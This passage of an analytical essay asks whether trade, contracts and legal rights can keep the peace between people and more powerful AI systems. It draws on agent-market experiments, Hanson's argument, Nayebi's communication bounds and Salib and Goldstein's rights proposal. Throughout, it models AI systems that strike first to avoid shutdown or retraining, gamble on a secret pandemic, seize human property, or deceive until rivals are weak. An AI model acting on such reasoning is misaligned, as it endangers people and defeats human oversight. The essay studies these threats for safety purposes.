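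But that market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they bargained badly with what they knew. After a five-minute chat, an agent could correctly predict which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. When agents misjudge what their owners want, a contract can bind them to a deal that neither owner would have chosen.

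### Choosing among many sellers

Competition between sellers should protect a buyer with a weak agent, since the agent can decline a bad offer and take a better one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents use that choice in a simulated market built at Microsoft. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with live music, and the customer's agent had to find a business that offered everything at the lowest price.

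A customer valued a fully satisfactory order at twice its average price, so if the average was $20 and the agent paid $15, the customer gained $25. If the restaurant had the right food but lacked the live music the customer wanted, the order was worth nothing and the customer lost $15.

When the market's search function gave agents the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible results. Agents did worse with an ordinary text search. Showing them 100 results instead of 3 reduced customers' total gain further, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

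All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering a better deal. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. If they don't, sellers will have more reason to invest in speed than in lower prices. A fixed proposal period would also help if the buyer's agent then saw all the proposals at once, in random order.

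## Can agreed rules replace shared values?

In all of these experiments, the agents were weaker than whatever enforced the rules. The program that ran *CoopEval* collected every payment, and no agent could take over the program. Future AI systems may have goals of their own, serve no principal and be stronger than any human enforcer. People might then be safe as long as everyone followed the same laws, or only if the systems cared about them.

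The economist Robin Hanson thinks law matters more than shared values. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI system that was indifferent to their existence. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson replied that people already live in peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs, thanks to trade, contracts, law and treaties. To use these, both sides must be able to translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect, but they don't have to want the same things.

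His argument has three premises:

- AI systems get most of what they want by trading for it.
- People and AI systems settle disputes under a law that both sides accept.
- The strongest systems obey that law even towards people who have little to offer them.

If all three are true, people don't need to care much about the systems' exact goals. Hanson compares a future in which people have few useful skills to retirement abroad. A retiree wants low prices and secure savings, and can have both in a country whose people hold quite different values. Hanson claims that worrying about values distracts people from better ways of keeping the peace, though he does not claim that values make no difference.

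### Where values still matter

Hanson makes some exceptions. An AI system might have preferences about how people live. If it disliked human music, for example, it might try to stop people from playing music even in their own homes. AI systems might also compete with people for the same scarce goods. If they became rich and liked sea views, they would outbid people for houses on the coast. Systems that preferred mountains would leave those houses affordable, so people may be better off living alongside systems with different tastes. Similar tastes help only where producers can spread a fixed cost over more buyers, as with films.

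Most goals take energy and land, so an AI system with no interest in anything people enjoy could still outbid people for what they need to live.

People would also get less from a system that traded with them than from one that cared about them. Suppose a treatment would be worth 100 to a patient who has only 10, and providing it would cost an AI system 20. The patient couldn't pay enough to make a deal. If the system valued the patient's welfare at a quarter of its own, it would count the treatment as worth 25 and provide it for free.

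Those who would rather rely on law reply that outsiders can't tell whether a system has such values and have to take the developer's word for it. An inspector can check whether a factory gives its workers the breaks the law requires, but can hardly check whether its policy on breaks is the best one for everybody. Similarly, people can watch for specific acts by an AI system more easily than they can judge its aims.

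This is a good reply while many parties still have some power. If one system could quickly take control of everything, nobody would be left to enforce the rules, and that system's values would matter most. A system's obedience is also limited evidence of what it will do once it can cheat safely. The agent that learned to cheat at Diplomacy kept nearly all of its agreements until the other players were too weak to retaliate.

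### Systems that gain by breaking the rules

Some supporters of legal rights for AI systems give the example of a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the law lets it own property, it can sell its services, buy wire and make paperclips openly. As long as it is about as capable as a person, theft or violence would put all of that at risk. Without property rights, it has to pursue its goal in secret, and people have to keep finding better ways to catch it.

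Property rights would not pacify a system that wanted to violate them as an end in itself. Supporters concede this but think such goals are rare.

Critics answer that a system can gain from a crime even if it doesn't value crime for its own sake. Owning property lets the paperclip maker produce more, but secretly starting a pandemic as well might let it produce more still, since AI systems don't fall ill. Suppose that a pandemic would double its wealth, but that it would lose everything if people found out. If the chance of discovery is 40%, it will end up on average with 1.2 times its present wealth. A system that cares only about its average wealth will take this gamble unless the chance of discovery is at least half. So property rights do not remove the need for detection and penalties.

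The two sides also disagree about why people obey the law. Critics think most people care deeply about the approval of those they respect, and never seriously consider theft or murder. On this view, a society can rely on mostly honest police and judges to restrain a small minority. If almost nobody cared about such approval, someone would have to watch the police and judges as well.

Supporters reply that people learned to respect property and contracts because it worked, and that AI systems could learn to do so for the same reason. They point out that many students began cheating with ChatGPT once it became an effective way to cheat. The example suggests that incentives explain much of people's honesty, but also that honesty can decline quickly when enforcement falls behind, which is what critics fear.

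### What it would take to agree on values

Relying on shared values also takes work, because people and AI systems would first have to agree about them. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much communication this could take. In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are very likely to be within a small margin ε of each other.

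Nayebi proves that there are cases in which no method can achieve this with less communication than a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many objectives require twice as much communication, and twice as many agents require four times as much. This is true even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, never lie and receive every message correctly.

This minimum is tiny for a small group. If the constant is 1, ten agents with 100 objectives and a margin of 1% need about 66,000 bits, which a computer can send in a fraction of a second. A billion agents would need nearly 10²¹ bits. The number of objectives, M, could also exceed a billion if each situation needed its own objective, since thirty yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish that many situations.

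Agents with limited computing power face a bigger problem. Nayebi gives a method by which they can reach agreement, but the upper limit on its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible situations. Even when two agents have only one objective, start from shared beliefs and accept loose margins, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A better method might be much faster, but any method that relies on sampling has trouble with rare situations. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million cases, agents need about a million samples to expect to see it once.

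These results concern the hardest cases, and most people's values may be much easier to reconcile. Parties can also agree about scores and still want different things. For example, two companies could agree exactly on what each would lose from a flooded queue but prefer different outcomes.

The same arithmetic applies to laws, because the parties have to agree on those too. But a law can cover far fewer objectives than a full description of human values. Nayebi advises settling on a small set of values that people can agree on, and concentrating testing on the situations that matter most for safety. A short list of prohibitions, such as those on violence and theft, fits this advice well, though the parties would still need some shared norms to interpret the list.

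### Law as an alliance against attackers

A law protects the weak only if the strong obey it. One reason they might is that law works like an alliance whose members have agreed in advance to side with the victim of any attack, so an attacker has to face everyone else. This protects even people with no power of their own, as long as most of the power stays in the alliance.

The members could still profit by turning on a weak minority together, but they would have to organise this in secret. If each plotter has a 5% chance of revealing the plan, a plot among three stays secret 86% of the time, but a plot among 50 does so only 8% of the time. The weak are therefore safer when many parties share power than when a few do. A thousand copies of one AI system might not make them safer, because copies with the same goals could act as a single party.

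Plotters also have to consider whether their success would encourage further attacks. Suppose ten parties own 10 each, and nine of them plunder the tenth, destroying half of its property. Each plunderer gains 0.56 from the 5 that is left. If this leads to a second attack, with the victim chosen at random from the nine, that attack will destroy another 5.28, or 0.59 per party. On average, each of the nine would have done better to leave the tenth party alone.

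This protection fails if there is an obvious line between the victim and everyone else. If the nine are AI systems and the tenth party is human, each system may expect the attacks to stop there, and so count on keeping its 0.56. The line also makes the plot easier to organise, because each system can guess which side the others will take without asking them. People therefore have a reason to avoid separate laws for humans and AI systems. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that the two groups live among each other, so that many alliances include members of both. He also wants the same institutions to settle disputes within and between the groups.

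It is hard to tell how much of the peace among humans this account explains. Most societies don't plunder their elderly, but the reason could be compassion rather than law. Companies are a closer comparison, since they often pursue profit single-mindedly and still mostly obey the law. But the people who run them need clean air and a peaceful country to live in. Companies also lobby to change the laws that restrain them, and AI systems could do the same.

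### Why the strongest party can't bind itself

An alliance can't restrain a party that is stronger than all its members together. No court can either, so the weak can't rely on the solution that Coase's reasoning might suggest, which is to pay that party to leave them alone. Suppose a ruler would gain 60 by seizing a factory, and its owners would lose 100. If the owners paid the ruler 80 not to seize it, both sides would be better off. But the ruler could take the 80 and seize the factory anyway. The owners foresee this and don't pay, so the ruler seizes the factory and the surplus of 40 is lost.

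The owners can't buy the ruler's power either. They could offer the ruler a generous pension for stepping down, but a ruler without power could not make them keep paying it.

A contract in which people and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would have the same defect. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if one side broke the contract, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it.

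Two such sides may still have good reason to avoid a war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives each more than 40% is better for both.

Peace becomes harder to keep when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people believe that AI systems will have a 90% chance of winning a war next year. The systems could then expect 72% from fighting and would refuse to accept less, leaving people with at most 28%. People would therefore do better to fight now, when they can expect 40%. A permanent guarantee of more than 40% for people could prevent the war, but nobody could hold the systems to it later. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who thought that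 Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power had made war inevitable.

Even a successful peace deal may leave the weaker side with very little. If AI systems were 99% certain to win a war against people, and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the systems could expect to get about 98% of the original resources by fighting. Both sides would still prefer a deal to a war, but the deal would be closer to extortion than to trade, because people could get no more than about 2%.

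### Rights to trade, own and sue

Salib and Goldstein think that the law can make peace more attractive before one side becomes that strong. They consider AI systems that have goals of their own, can anticipate what people will do, and could fight people without being sure of winning. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would want to shut it down or retrain it if its goals differed from the developer's, and the system would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, giving the AI systems' payoff first:

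| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI systems would change nothing, because they already expect people to shut them down.

Giving AI systems a right to stay switched on would also not be enough if people continued to exploit their work. The systems would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting. People would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the systems to leaving them alone, and if people left them alone, the systems would attack. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 between them. This is possible if the total is 5,000, as in the table, but not if losses from conflict reduce it to 3,999. Such a right would also leave people worse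 off, so AI systems would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A system could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals, and the deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. The three rights depend on each other. Without property rights, the owner could confiscate whatever the system earned. Without the right to sue, people could get better terms by threatening to damage the system.

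In Salib and Goldstein's model, each deal gives both sides a payoff of 3. An attack gives the attacker a single payoff of 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that cooperation is then the best strategy.

This conclusion depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier earnings, so only future deals could deter it. In the three-round version in the article's appendix, each deal earns 4 and an attack earns 10. After two deals, a party has 8, and a third would bring it to 12. If it attacks instead, it ends up with 10 under the model's assumption, but 18 if it keeps its earlier earnings.

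Future trade is also worth less if it might stop. Salib and Goldstein ignore this, writing that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal has a chance d of leading to another, the expected value of all the deals is 3/(1 − d). If d is 99.9%, this comes to 3,000, and no number of further deals can raise it to the 5,000 that an attack is worth. Trade is worth more than an attack only if d is above 99.94%. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger deals would lower this threshold. But their argument works only if trade is valuable enough and likely enough to continue.

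Each side also has to trust the other. If one side expects an attack, it does better by attacking too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be more than 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems can threaten anyone. People would then show good faith by giving up work they could have taken for free.

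Granting AI systems rights would be a more convincing sign if people could not take the rights back, but people have as much trouble binding themselves as AI systems do. Salib and Goldstein say that people would probably unite against AI systems after a serious attack, and that the rights would be unlikely to stop them. This makes the proposal safer for people, but it also gives AI systems less reason to rely on the rights.

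An AI system could also use its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely and any broad right to privacy. These precautions are sensible, but they create the kind of legal distinction between people and AI systems that Hanson wants to avoid.

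There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from human groups, whose members can all do much the same work, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if one side could do every job better.

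### When trade stops protecting people

People could be worse than AI systems at every job and still have work to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. That half hour would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes an hour. An AI system might pay people to maintain its computers for the same reason, if it could use its chips for more valuable work.

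An AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Suppose a robot can do a job with 5 units of energy, whereas a person needs 50 units for food, heating and transport. A system that is short of energy will offer a person no more than 5 units for the job, which isn't enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails in this case. Hanson notes that something similar happened to horses when cars replaced them, since most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

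Unlike horses, people can own property. Hanson argues that interest rates have long been high enough for modest savings to support many descendants, provided that property rights are secure. But if people live entirely on their savings, AI systems may lose little by ending trade with them, so something other than the benefits of trade has to keep the savings safe.

A calculation shows when AI systems would gain more by seizing people's property than by trading with them. Suppose the systems and people own 100 each. If the systems attack and win, they gain 80, because the fighting destroys the rest of what people own. If they are defeated, they lose their own 100. If they trade instead, and there is always a 95% chance that trade will continue for another year, trade is worth on average 20 times what they earn from it each year.

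| Situation | Systems' chance of winning | Yearly gain from trade | Value of attacking | Value of trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides are evenly matched | 50% | 2 | −10 | 40 |
| The systems are much stronger | 90% | 2 | 62 | 40 |
| The systems are much stronger, but people are more useful | 90% | 4 | 62 | 80 |
| The systems are much stronger, and people have nothing to sell | 90% | 0 | 62 | 0 |
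| As above, but other AI systems defend people | 30% | 0 | −46 | 0 |

Trade can keep the peace even when AI systems are much stronger than people, but only if people remain useful enough. Once people have nothing to sell, they depend on others to defend them. So Hanson has to assume that the strong will obey the law even towards people with little to offer. Gains from trade alone can't justify that assumption, because it concerns the people with the least to trade.

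People could also reduce what AI systems would gain from an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems much more than it hurt people. If this lowered the value of victory from 80 to 10, an attack with a 90% chance of success would have an expected value of −1, so AI systems would do better not to attack even if people had nothing to sell. But AI systems that were certain to win would still gain 10 by attacking, so only their values could restrain them.
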